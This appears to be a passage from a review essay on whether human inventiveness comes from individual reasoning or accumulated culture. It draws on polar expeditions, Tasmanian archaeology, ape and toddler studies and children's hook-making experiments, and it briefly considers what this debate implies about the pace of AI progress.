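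Lead poisoning once looked like another strong candidate. In the 1980s the anthropologist Owen Beattie and his team found high levels of lead in the crew's remains and suspected the solder in the food tins. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), in *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, used X-rays to map the lead inside a dozen of the sailors' bones. Bone renews itself throughout life, so heavy exposure on the voyage should have concentrated lead in the newest bone, and men who survived to King William Island should have had more of it there than those who died in the first winter. The two groups looked similar, and the newest bone showed no consistent sharp rise. The crew's exposure also did not look unusual beside that of sailors from a Royal Navy cemetery in Antigua, although the study imaged bones from only two of those sailors. Swanston and colleagues conclude that lead did not play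 a pivotal role. But Millar, Bowman and Battersby (2014), in *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead*, estimate that lead levels varied widely across the crew, with little or no effect on some men and significant effects on others.

Evidence from Cavell (2009), *Going native in the north*, weakens the popular explanation that Franklin's sailors were too proud to live like the Inuit. Cavell notes that no detailed records of the expedition survive, so there is no direct evidence of what its members thought or tried. She looked instead at what British newspapers and magazines printed during the search. In the early 1850s most writers assumed that the men had adopted Inuit ways to survive, and did not consider this shameful. This is evidence about attitudes in Britain rather than on the ships, but it makes a blanket refusal less likely.

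The sailors may have had little chance to learn. They had no interpreter, and two officers compiled a list of useful words only at their last stop in Greenland. Their ships froze in on the side of the island away from the Inuit villages, which Bayne puts within about ten days' travel. They also had food and shelter on board until 1848, so they had less reason to practise hunting seals or building with snow. They therefore didn't spend the full two years trying to solve the problem. By the time they had to live off the land, they were weak and had a few months at most.

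Group size does not explain the deaths of Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills, a case Boyd and colleagues mention only in passing. In 1861 the two men and a companion, John King, ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but apparently without all the steps that make it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the men kept getting weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him until a rescue party came.

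Historians still argue about how much the nardoo contributed to the deaths. If it did contribute, it illustrates a kind of problem that individuals struggle to solve by learning on their own. The food was filling, the harm came on slowly, and hunger and exhaustion could have produced similar weakness, so three intelligent men had little chance of tracing the harm to a missing step in the cooking.

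Cases like these are good evidence that people need inherited knowledge to live in difficult places. They can't show that individual reasoning contributes little, because everyone in them could reason, and they differed in how much local knowledge they had. Measuring what reasoning adds would require people who had the knowledge but could not reason with it, and there is no historical case of such a group.

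### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, unlike a stranded crew, had always lived in their surroundings. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept heat in elsewhere. They couldn't hunt caribou, could catch seals for only part of the year, and took few of the fish that filled nearby streams.

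Boyd and colleagues attribute the losses to an epidemic in the 1820s, which apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable people. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so there were no old kayaks to take apart and copy. The Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks, leisters and bows had existed, but did not know how to make them. About 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and the Polar Inuit took up the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, then grew.

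The Polar Inuit knew that a person can cross water in a skin boat and shoot a caribou with a bow, which one might expect to be the hardest insights to come by. They lacked the details needed to make such tools work, and nobody recovered those details in about 40 years. It is hard to argue that the tools had stopped being useful, since people adopted them as soon as someone could teach them. This also makes a shortage of materials less likely, unless the migrants brought materials with them.

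The case is still limited because it involves one small population recovering from an epidemic, and nobody recorded whether people tried to build a kayak and failed or were too busy getting food to try. The new kayaks at first resembled the wide ones of Baffin Island, but over the next half century they came to resemble the narrow ones of West Greenland. The Polar Inuit may have redesigned the boat for local conditions, which would be a good example of improvisation building on a copied design, or they may have copied it again from West Greenlanders.

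### The Tasmanian dispute

Tasmania, the case Henrich built his model to explain, has been an island for more than 10,000 years. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a profile of Henrich, Holmes (2016) lists bone tools, stone spear points, fishing and fitted clothing among the things the islanders gradually lost, and says in a picture caption that they also lost the ability to make fire. The claim about fire is doubtful. Early European visitors saw Tasmanians carrying burning sticks from camp to camp, but as the botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002, that doesn't mean they couldn't light a new fire.

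The evidence is better for bone tools and fishing. At Rocky Cape in northwest Tasmania, the archaeologist Rhys Jones found bone points and many fish bones in older layers, but neither in layers from roughly the last 3,500 years. Henrich argues that there were too few people to keep up difficult skills. His critics, including the anthropologist Dwight Read, reply that the islanders' tools suited the food they lived on. Seals and shellfish may have given them more fat for less work than fish did, and the islanders would have stopped making bone points once they no longer needed them.

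Henrich's model predicts that a small population will lose its hardest skills first, but a sharpened piece of bone is not hard to make. He suggests that the bone points were used for a harder task, such as sewing fitted clothes for cold weather. That is possible, but clothing rots, so archaeologists have little chance of checking. Comparing Tasmania with mainland Australia doesn't settle the matter either. When Europeans arrived, mainland people had many tools that Tasmanians lacked, but mainlanders may have invented some of these after Tasmania became an island, in which case Tasmanians never lost them.

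How people responded when offered what they had lost can help explain why they lost it. The Polar Inuit took up kayaks immediately. European visitors to Tasmania in the eighteenth century reported that the islanders refused fish, even when others had already caught it. People who only lacked the skill to catch fish would have had no reason to refuse it. The refusal suggests a change in taste or a taboo, which counts against lost skill as the whole explanation for why they stopped fishing. It is not evidence about why they lost clothing or spear points. Tasmania is therefore much weaker evidence than the Polar Inuit that small populations lose useful technology against their interests.

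### Do larger populations have more tools?

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific island societies at about the time of early European contact. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, and tools with more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds. Tonga, with 17,500, had 55, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The relation is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds. It remains when Hawaii is excluded, though the correlation between the number of tool kinds and the logarithm of population falls from about 0.86 to about 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

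Choosing islands that all relied on the sea reduces differences in what people needed tools for, but it doesn't show whether population size affects tools or tools affect population size. A larger population may produce better fishing tools, which can also help an island feed more people.

Studies of hunter-gatherers point to a different cause. *Where innovations flourish* (Lew-Levy, Milks and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 20 hunter-gatherer societies by Mark Collard and colleagues, in which those at higher risk of running out of food had more diverse toolkits, probably because people make more specialised equipment where a failed hunt may mean starvation. The survey did not find a similar effect for population size. The Central Inuit, who lived in small groups and had very elaborate tools, fit this explanation well. However, in a 2013 study of 40 farming and herding societies, Collard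 and another group of colleagues found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, even after allowing for risk.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the whole case for explaining cultural complexity by population size was weak. In their view, the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, the hunter-gatherer evidence goes against them, and archaeologists have better explanations for Tasmania and other supposed examples. Henrich, Boyd and several colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They said the models depend on how many people share ideas, which a census of one hunter-gatherer group measures badly because its members also learn from neighbouring groups. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which larger groups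 did better.

The reply is consistent with Henrich's equation, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers could explain any small group with many tools by saying it had useful neighbours, so they need to measure contact before they look at the tools. Kline and Boyd rated each island's contact as high or low, but ten islands are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of population with much confidence.

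The dispute over population size is also separate from the one about inherited knowledge. Even if Vaesen and colleagues are right that risk matters more than population size, a Netsilik hunter still had to learn his methods from other people. Risk explains why a society would want a better harpoon, but not whether one inventor or twenty generations designed it.

### When tools became too complex for one inventor

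Archaeologists have recently approached that question by counting the steps needed to make a stone tool. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, divided toolmaking methods into distinct procedures, such as preparing an edge before striking it. For comparison, they counted the procedures in simpler cases, including stone tools made by other primates and by untrained people, and found between one and six. Methods older than about 1.8 million years fell within that range. Methods from about 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago required four to seven procedures, and later ones required as many as 18.

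Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers were accumulating knowledge over generations by about 600,000 years ago, before our species appeared. The date could be too late, because wood, hide and cord seldom survive, and people may have built up complex ways of using them much earlier. The untrained toolmakers also had only limited practice, so one person might work out more than they did over a lifetime of working stone. The count of steps also doesn't show whether toolmakers added each one by accident or on purpose.

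## Comparisons with other animals, and what they imply about the pace of AI

Counting the steps needed to make a stone tool can suggest when people began to build on each other's work, but not how their minds had changed. Psychologists look for that change by comparing people with living apes. If humans are more intelligent than apes in every way, a young child should outperform an ape on problems about both objects and other people. If humans are mainly better at learning from each other, the child should be ahead only on the social problems, because the other advantages take years of learning to appear.

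### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved, or using a stick to reach it. The other six were about other minds. In one, the experimenter showed the child or ape how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, then let them try to solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

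| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities apes lack. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

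The averages make the pattern look tidier than it is. Learning from a demonstration counts for a third of the social score but was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20. The tie on causality depends on a single trial with the stick, in which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded and only 23 per cent of the children. Children did better on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where the food was, scoring about 80 per cent against the chimpanzees' 63.

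So the results don't rule out the view that humans are unusually good at causal reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case, although they think it probably evolved first for understanding people. The hypothesis they reject, that humans have more of every mental ability, also differs somewhat from the cognitive niche view. Pinker includes language and cooperation in the niche, and Cosmides and Tooby think the mind has many specialised parts.

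### Objections to the comparison

Human experimenters gave all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The apes had also grown up in close contact with people, and they approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did.

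*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* makes a broader criticism of studies that compare apes with children. Usually only the apes are in cages, and the two groups also differ in age, preparation and recruitment. Any of these differences could be mistaken for a difference between species. Barriers alone make dogs worse at following human cues, for example. Herrmann and colleagues partly dealt with this by seating the children behind a plastic window, as they did some of the apes. But each child had a parent in the room, and the researchers could not match the upbringings of German toddlers and sanctuary chimpanzees.

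The children's upbringing is the harder problem. By the age of two and a half, a child has spent thousands of hours with adults who point at things, name them and show how they work. If Heyes is right that people learn how to imitate, the children's score of 86 per cent may partly reflect this training. The test can show that toddlers are much better than apes at learning from a human demonstration, but not how much of the difference is innate.

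Their age also limits what the tie on the physical tasks can tell us. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, and 10 on average, so the study compared many adolescent and adult apes with toddlers. *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead. They were ahead on social tasks from the start. Both explanations of human inventiveness fit this result. The children may have pulled ahead because they were learning from other people, or because human reasoning takes longer to mature.

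It is also somewhat unclear what the physical tasks measure. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. If the tests can't distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that they reason equally well.

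The abilities to learn from others and to solve problems alone may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean orangutans. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better learning abilities in general, which also help its members solve problems alone. If so, the cultural explanation would predict that humans are cleverer individually, and evidence that they are would not count against it.

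### What an animal can work out for itself

Another approach is to ask what apes learn from each other in the wild. Some chimpanzee communities crack nuts with stones, while others with the same nuts and stones do not. One explanation is that this is a local tradition that each generation copies from the last. Claudio Tennie and his colleagues proposed another in 2009. They argued that ape traditions lie wholly or mostly within the "zone of latent solutions", the set of behaviours that members of a species can work out for themselves, given the right materials, motivation and circumstances. On this account, a young chimpanzee that sees others near a pile of nuts and stones becomes interested in the nuts and stones, and then works out the technique for itself.

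*The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with the game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. Errors build up, and the last player may hear something very different from the original. In the paper's second version, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a helper behind that player whispers the original sentence. All the players end up with nearly the same sentence, so someone watching might think they had copied it from each other. On this view, apes are playing the second game, while humans can play the first, where good changes can build up because changes are passed from player to player.

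Researchers test whether animals can work out a behaviour without copying it by giving untaught animals the materials and waiting. Wild chimpanzees scoop algae from water with sticks, and captive chimpanzees that had never seen them do it started scooping without a demonstration. Several captive groups of primates have also worked out nut-cracking. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts in much the same way for at least 4,300 years, which suggests they aren't copying each other, because copying should have introduced some changes, if only by mistake. Tennie and colleagues concede that this evidence isn't decisive, because a technique may also stay the same when it is hard to improve, as with a type of bone tool that Neanderthals made and leatherworkers still use.

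Some researchers who study wild apes think this sets an unfair standard. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that nobody requires proof of imitation or teaching before calling a human custom cultural. People, too, copy many things they could easily have invented. Testing one behaviour at a time also leaves out the sheer number of things foragers know, which was Sterelny's point.

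### A crow and a piece of wire

A New Caledonian crow called Betty made the bucket-and-wire task famous. In 2002 she and her mate were in an experiment with a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. When her mate flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent a straight piece into a hook and lifted out the bucket. Wild crows of her species were known to carve hooks from forked twigs, but nobody had seen one bend a tool. Her hook became a textbook example of animal invention, made more impressive by the fact that most children fail the same task until about the age of eight.

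Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues later caught 18 wild crows and gave them plant stems and food hidden in holes (*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, 2016). The crows made 85 hooked tools, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts. One wedged the stem in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. Researchers had caught Betty in the wild as a young bird, so she may have been applying an old habit to a new material.

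Betty may still have understood something about hooks. In later trials she learned to bend straight aluminium strips and to straighten ones that were too curved, which a fixed habit would not easily explain. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out understanding, but they suggest that the original experiment needed a second task that a crow could solve without bending the wire. If Betty had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation. They think rooks now provide the best case for such understanding in birds, because captive rooks have bent wire into hooks and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food.

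New Caledonian crows also seem to make some tools that they can't easily invent. In some areas they cut the barbed edge of pandanus leaves into long, stepped strips. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, captive adults that had never made these tools did not start making them when researchers gave them the leaves, although they were skilled with sticks. Young crows that make the leaf tools have at least one parent that does.

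### Two puzzle boxes

On 6 March 2024, two research teams reported that animals had learned from others what they had failed to discover alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) describe leaving a box with each of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch one of about 75 wooden balls lying around the box, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back. In three months no chimpanzee worked the drawer successfully, though each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts. The boxes stayed for eight more months, and keepers never found a ball inside.

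The researchers then trained one female from each group, for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to use the box. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts from close by. But another chimpanzee, Maggie, saw 289 successful attempts and never learned.

The trained females may not be the only reason the other chimpanzees learned, because the box now also stood at the fence of the indoor quarters and a person handed out the peanuts. The best evidence that watching mattered is therefore the order in which the chimpanzees learned. Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared this order with a record of who had watched whom, and found that chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. By their most cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes learned over five times as fast as a similar one that had seen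 none. They leave open what the animals learned by watching. Some may have copied the whole sequence, while others may have noticed only that balls go in the drawer and worked out the rest.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a box with sugar water under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Bumblebees can find simpler solutions without a demonstrator. In two colonies, 13 bees had done so with an earlier box that needed only one push.

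Even the demonstrators learned the two-step box only after the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to about 13 hours, and five of them learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step. All five had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrator made two separate pushes succeeded. A bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator would have squeezed past the tabs too, so it could have learned the solution without understanding it or deliberately imitating the demonstrator.

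These numbers are small, and only two of the five bees later opened ten or more boxes alone. Bridges and colleagues can't rule out that one bee in a million might solve the box by itself. But the longest test outlasted the recorded foraging life of every bee in a study of 49, so for practical purposes a bee couldn't work out the solution alone.

### What remains unique to humans

These results count against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not have discovered alone. They don't show that other animals build on each other's discoveries, because in both studies people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. Cumulative culture requires animals to add to a solution as well as pass it on, and the bees and chimpanzees passed it on without adding a step.

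They also don't show that apes can learn every technique this way. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees received increasing help over six stages but never learned to make or use sharp flakes. Four animals are too few to establish what chimpanzees in general can do, but the result suggests that success with one box may not carry over to other skills.

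Better evidence of improvement comes from animals that travel. When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair of homing pigeons, the pairs found more efficient routes than pairs that stayed together or birds that flew alone. However, a single pigeon might eventually find the best route alone, so the changing pairs may only have improved faster. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to places where hunting had wiped out earlier herds. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grass higher up.

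*Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* distinguishes between improving one kind of thing, such as a route, as other animals mostly do, and combining different physical effects, as people do. The sinew-backed Inuit bow is an example of such a combination. No known animal tradition has developed by combining effects in this way.

The bees suggest that a lack of opportunity can also keep animals from accumulating culture, even when they can learn difficult skills from each other. Their colonies usually last less than a year, and each new queen starts with little chance to learn from experienced workers, so a discovery would disappear by the next spring.

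### From apes to the pace of AI

Some AI researchers use the difference between apes and humans to predict whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a leap. Human brains are only about three times the size of other apes' brains, and humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have landed on the moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in how a mind works can enormously increase what it can do, so an AI system might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability after a few improvements in design.

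The economist Robin Hanson debated this with him in 2008 and gave more credit to culture. He argued that humans pulled ahead because they could share what they discovered and keep adding to it. He therefore expected AI to advance like the rest of the economy, through many organisations that borrow or buy each other's improvements, and thought it unlikely that one machine would get far ahead of the rest.

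Henrich's model of population size shows how both could be looking at the same facts. In a group of 800 learners, average skill slowly falls if the typical learner ends up 7.3β below the person they copied, and slowly rises if the shortfall is 7.2β. After a thousand generations, the first group would have lost 38β and the second gained 62β. The model is too simple for these numbers to mean much, but they illustrate that a very small improvement in learning can eventually produce a huge difference in technology. So we can't infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees that a human alone is vastly more capable than a chimpanzee alone.

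On this reading, a population makes the enormous jump only once, when it starts to keep its improvements. After that, learning a little better only speeds up its progress. An AI system slightly better than people at using human knowledge would therefore speed up progress as a brilliant new colleague would, without repeating the jump that separated humans from other animals.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view have a good reply to the strongest version of this argument, that brains hardly matter. The chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up around people, yet they learned very little from a human demonstration. Being near human culture is not enough without a brain that can use it. But this is as much evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ in their ability to learn from others as it is that they differ in their ability to reason.

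Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, objects to the comparison for a different reason. In his view, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that made humans powerful, such as making technology and passing on knowledge. An ape that taught its neighbours a better technique would have helped the group much more than itself, and natural selection acts mostly on the benefit to individuals. Once conditions changed to make these abilities worth having, they improved quickly. But AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start. They should find the easy improvements early, so Christiano expects weaker systems to be quite useful before much stronger ones arrive.

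Christiano's contrast is persuasive but incomplete. Developers train large language models partly by having them predict text, and some abilities they care about may emerge as by-products, much as mathematics emerged from brains that evolved for other purposes. But unlike evolution, which could not look ahead, developers keep testing for such abilities and can train for them once they find them.

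### Machines that start with human culture

A contributor to the forum LessWrong has applied the cultural explanation to large language models. Early humans gained little from being good at learning from others until there was a stock of knowledge to learn from, and that stock could not form without good learners. Once both began to grow, each made the other more valuable, and progress became very fast. Language models don't have this problem, because they can learn from human writing from the start of training. The contributor expects them to get steadily better at using a stock of knowledge that stays roughly the same size, at least until AI systems add a lot to it themselves. If so, the contrast between chimpanzees and humans would be only weak evidence for a sudden leap in AI.

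The toddler study can't support this argument's claim that apes fall far behind only in cultural skills. The contributor also argues that humans were not much better than chimpanzees at getting what they wanted until agriculture and science. That is hard to reconcile with the Netsilik, who had neither but lived well in the Arctic. Even so, the point about deadlock still holds, because whatever made humans good at learning, chimpanzees had no large store of accumulated knowledge to learn from.

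It is less clear that starting with human culture makes progress gradual. A system that could tell which inherited practices work, and why, might improve on them much faster than people have. For example, a machine that found the real reason for Fiji's food taboos could drop any unnecessary ones and extend the useful ones to other foods. Developers could also train systems on experiments or simulations, so the systems' knowledge need not be limited to what people have written.

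### Why the dispute may settle little

Others in the debate doubt that the history of human intelligence can settle how fast AI will advance, whether that intelligence is individual or collective. People accumulate knowledge slowly, mostly for biological reasons. They die, learn less easily as they age, need sleep, and have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and practice. Nobody can copy an expert's brain. Software has none of these limits, and once developers have trained a model, they can run many copies with the same skills.

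The ability to copy AI systems would be an advantage whether humans owe their power to individual reasoning or to culture. Developers could copy the best reasoner, and the copies could share what they learn much more easily than people can. In Henrich's model, exact copying would keep a skill from fading even in a very small population. Social learning may also matter less to a machine, since people need it partly because their brains are limited in size and their lives are short. A system without those limits could keep learning for itself, although starting with what people know would still save it a great deal of time.

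This reply weakens the arguments on both sides, including the cultural argument for gradual progress, but it does not establish that progress will be sudden. Although copying a finished model is easy, combining what several copies have separately learned is harder, and only direct tests can show whether populations of AI agents can build on each other's work. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes and think of the same ideas, whereas progress in Henrich's model depends on differences between learners. Some discoveries need slow experiments. For example, a thousand copies could propose a thousand changes to a kayak in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the boats and test them at sea.

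## Experiments on people who must invent a tool alone

Psychologists can measure individual invention directly by giving someone an unfamiliar problem and useful materials, with nobody to copy. They have most often used the bucket-and-wire problem, which they adapted for children after the crow Betty solved it. Nearly all the children who fail to invent the hook can make one once they have watched someone else do it.

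### The hook task

Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014), in *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, used a transparent tube 22 cm tall with a 4 cm opening, fixed to a board so that children couldn't tip it over. A small bucket with a sticker inside sat at the bottom. Each child had a straight pipe cleaner (a wire covered in soft fibres) and a piece of string, which was not useful for the task.

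The procedure varies a little between studies. In *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* (Beck, Williams and colleagues, 2016), the experimenter and the child first bend pipe cleaners around a pen, so the child knows they bend. The experimenter then points out the bucket and says the child can keep the sticker if they get it out. The child has one minute and gets encouragement but no hints. If they fail, the experimenter bends a pipe cleaner into a hook in front of them and lets them try again.

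Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, were the first to give children the task. Fewer than a tenth of those under five made a hook, according to Rawlings (2022), and about half of those aged seven and eight got the bucket out. Cutting (2024), in *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?*, puts the success rate at 80 per cent by age ten, though Rawlings notes that almost a third of the 11-year-olds failed. After the demonstration, nearly all the children succeeded, even the youngest. The experimenter had held the new hook sideways and never put it in the tube, so the children still had to work out how to use it.

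Other researchers have found the same gap. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, tested 208 French and Serbian children aged 5 to 12. Only 67 (32 per cent) made a working hook within a minute. The other 141 then watched an adult make a hook but not use it, and 124 of them (88 per cent) got the reward.

A gap like this will appear with any problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to carry out. Someone who has spent an hour on a crossword clue can fill in the answer immediately if a friend tells them. So the gap does not by itself show that children are poor inventors or that humans have a special talent for copying. The gap is surprising because the solution seems easy. Adults typically solve the task without difficulty, and children as young as four choose a ready-made hook over a straight pipe cleaner when offered both.

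Frick and colleagues also tested how selectively children copy. For 80 of the children who had failed, the adult first put a piece of string around the jar, which achieved nothing, and then made the hook. Twenty-two of them copied the useless step too, which is the kind of copying that Boyd and colleagues describe in bow-making. The other 58 left out the string, so most of them probably understood which step would help.

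### Why children don't think of a hook

Researchers have ruled out several simple explanations for children's failure to invent a hook. Children who make one after a demonstration have the dexterity, and those who choose a ready-made hook recognise that it would work. They also know that pipe cleaners bend, since practice with the material made no difference. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, list other changes that did not help, such as telling children to make something, prompting them to try a different approach, and having a puppet present the task to draw attention away from the experimenter.

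In 2016 Beck and colleagues looked for a mental ability that distinguishes the children who succeed. They first tested divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, in 40 children aged five to seven. The children had two minutes to turn blank circles into as many pictures as they could, and a minute each to list uses for a brick and a blanket. Nineteen of the 40 solved the hook task, but divergent thinking scores did not predict which children would. With so few children, the study could have missed a modest effect.

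A second study measured executive functions, abilities such as resisting a first impulse, keeping information in mind and switching attention. These did not predict success either, but the number of words a child understood did. Beck and colleagues suggest that vocabulary may be a rough measure of general intelligence (g), in which case the hook task would partly measure g too. But children learn words from other people, so the result could also mean that children who have learned more from others are better at inventing alone.

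Many of these researchers think the task is difficult because it is "ill-structured". A child who has to make a hook knows where the bucket is and where it should end up, but must work out how to get it there. This requires remembering that a hook can lift a handle and that a pipe cleaner bends, then combining these facts. Choosing between a hook and a straight wire is a well-structured problem, because the child is given both options.

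*The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation*, a study of 110 children aged four to six, gives this explanation some support. The older children could make a hook after seeing a finished one, but only if they had also handled the materials beforehand. The younger children failed even with both kinds of help. This suggests that older children can combine the facts once they have them in mind, but struggle to recall them unprompted.

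However, Beck and colleagues' second study in 2016 separately measured how well children solve ill-structured problems, and this measure did not predict who would make a hook. The label "ill-structured" may therefore describe what is hard about the task without identifying an ability that the successful children have.

Showing children part of the answer helps only in some cases. In one experiment that Cutting describes, the pipe cleaner already had a hook at one end, but the other end was curled so that it wouldn't go into the tube. Among children aged three to five, 45 per cent made a working tool, compared with 14 per cent of those who couldn't see a hook. In another experiment, children who received an oversized hook and a straight pipe cleaner did worse than children who received two straight ones. Cutting suggests that children expect adults to give them things that work, and so don't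 think of changing them. If so, being used to learning from adults can make children worse at inventing.

Children remember the solution well once they have learned it. Beck and colleagues retested a group of four-to-six-year-olds after three months. The share who made a hook without a new demonstration had risen from none to 71 per cent among the younger children, and from 16 to 68 per cent among the older ones. But children who had made a hook from a pipe cleaner generally couldn't make one from wooden rods for the same tube. The artisans in Sterelny's account could adapt to unfamiliar materials, but they had practised for years, while most of these children had seen a single demonstration.

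### Using two tools at once

Colbourne and colleagues think children struggle to imagine how objects will fit together when nothing in front of them shows it. For example, it is hard to tell from a straight pipe cleaner how a bent one would catch the handle. If they are right, children should have the same difficulty with problems that involve no toolmaking.

They tested this with a box that contained a prize ball on a small platform. The child had to push open a gate at the bottom with a thick rod, which unblocked a smaller hole at the top. The child then had to poke a straw through that hole to knock the ball down. In the easier version, the gate stayed open, so the child could use one tool after the other. In the harder version, the child had to hold the gate open with the rod while poking with the straw. Most of the 98 children tried both versions. The table shows the percentage who succeeded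 without a demonstration.

| Age group | One tool after the other | Both tools together |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-olds | 16 | 0 |
| 7-year-olds | 60 | 34 |
| 9-year-olds | 77 | 43 |

The harder version also takes more coordination, which matters most for the youngest children. Of the 32 five-year-olds who later saw a demonstration, 13 still needed physical help with one of the tools, so some might have failed even if they had thought of the solution. The nine-year-olds' results are better evidence that the difficulty was in inventing the solution, because all 18 who saw a demonstration then solved the puzzle by themselves.

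Earlier experience with the box also helped. Among children who began with the easier version, 35 per cent went on to solve the harder one, compared with 15 per cent of those who began with the harder version. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, Sterelny's point about the inventions that cord makes possible.

### Children in different societies

One possible reason for the low success rates is that children in rich countries grow up with ready-made objects and rarely have to make anything. Mark Nielsen and colleagues tested this with Bushman children in South Africa, who receive less direct instruction than urban children and make more of their own playthings. None of the 24 Bushman children made a hook from a straight pipe cleaner, and they performed no differently from children in urban Australia.

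The children were only three to five years old, and hardly any child of that age solves the task anywhere, so the test could not have shown much of an advantage for either group. To find out whether upbringing matters, researchers have to compare children old enough for some of them to succeed.

Frick and colleagues compared how often children in a French city and children in a small town and a village in Serbia invented the hook. The Serbian families were poorer and their local shops sold few toys, but the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups. All the children attended school, so the comparison can't show whether schooling affects invention.

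*Creation across culture* (2019) did find a cultural difference. Children had to turn incomplete tools into ones that could push a sticker out of a tube. Western children did this more often than children in the non-Western groups, who all performed similarly. But many children who did not make the intended tool used the materials in another way that worked.

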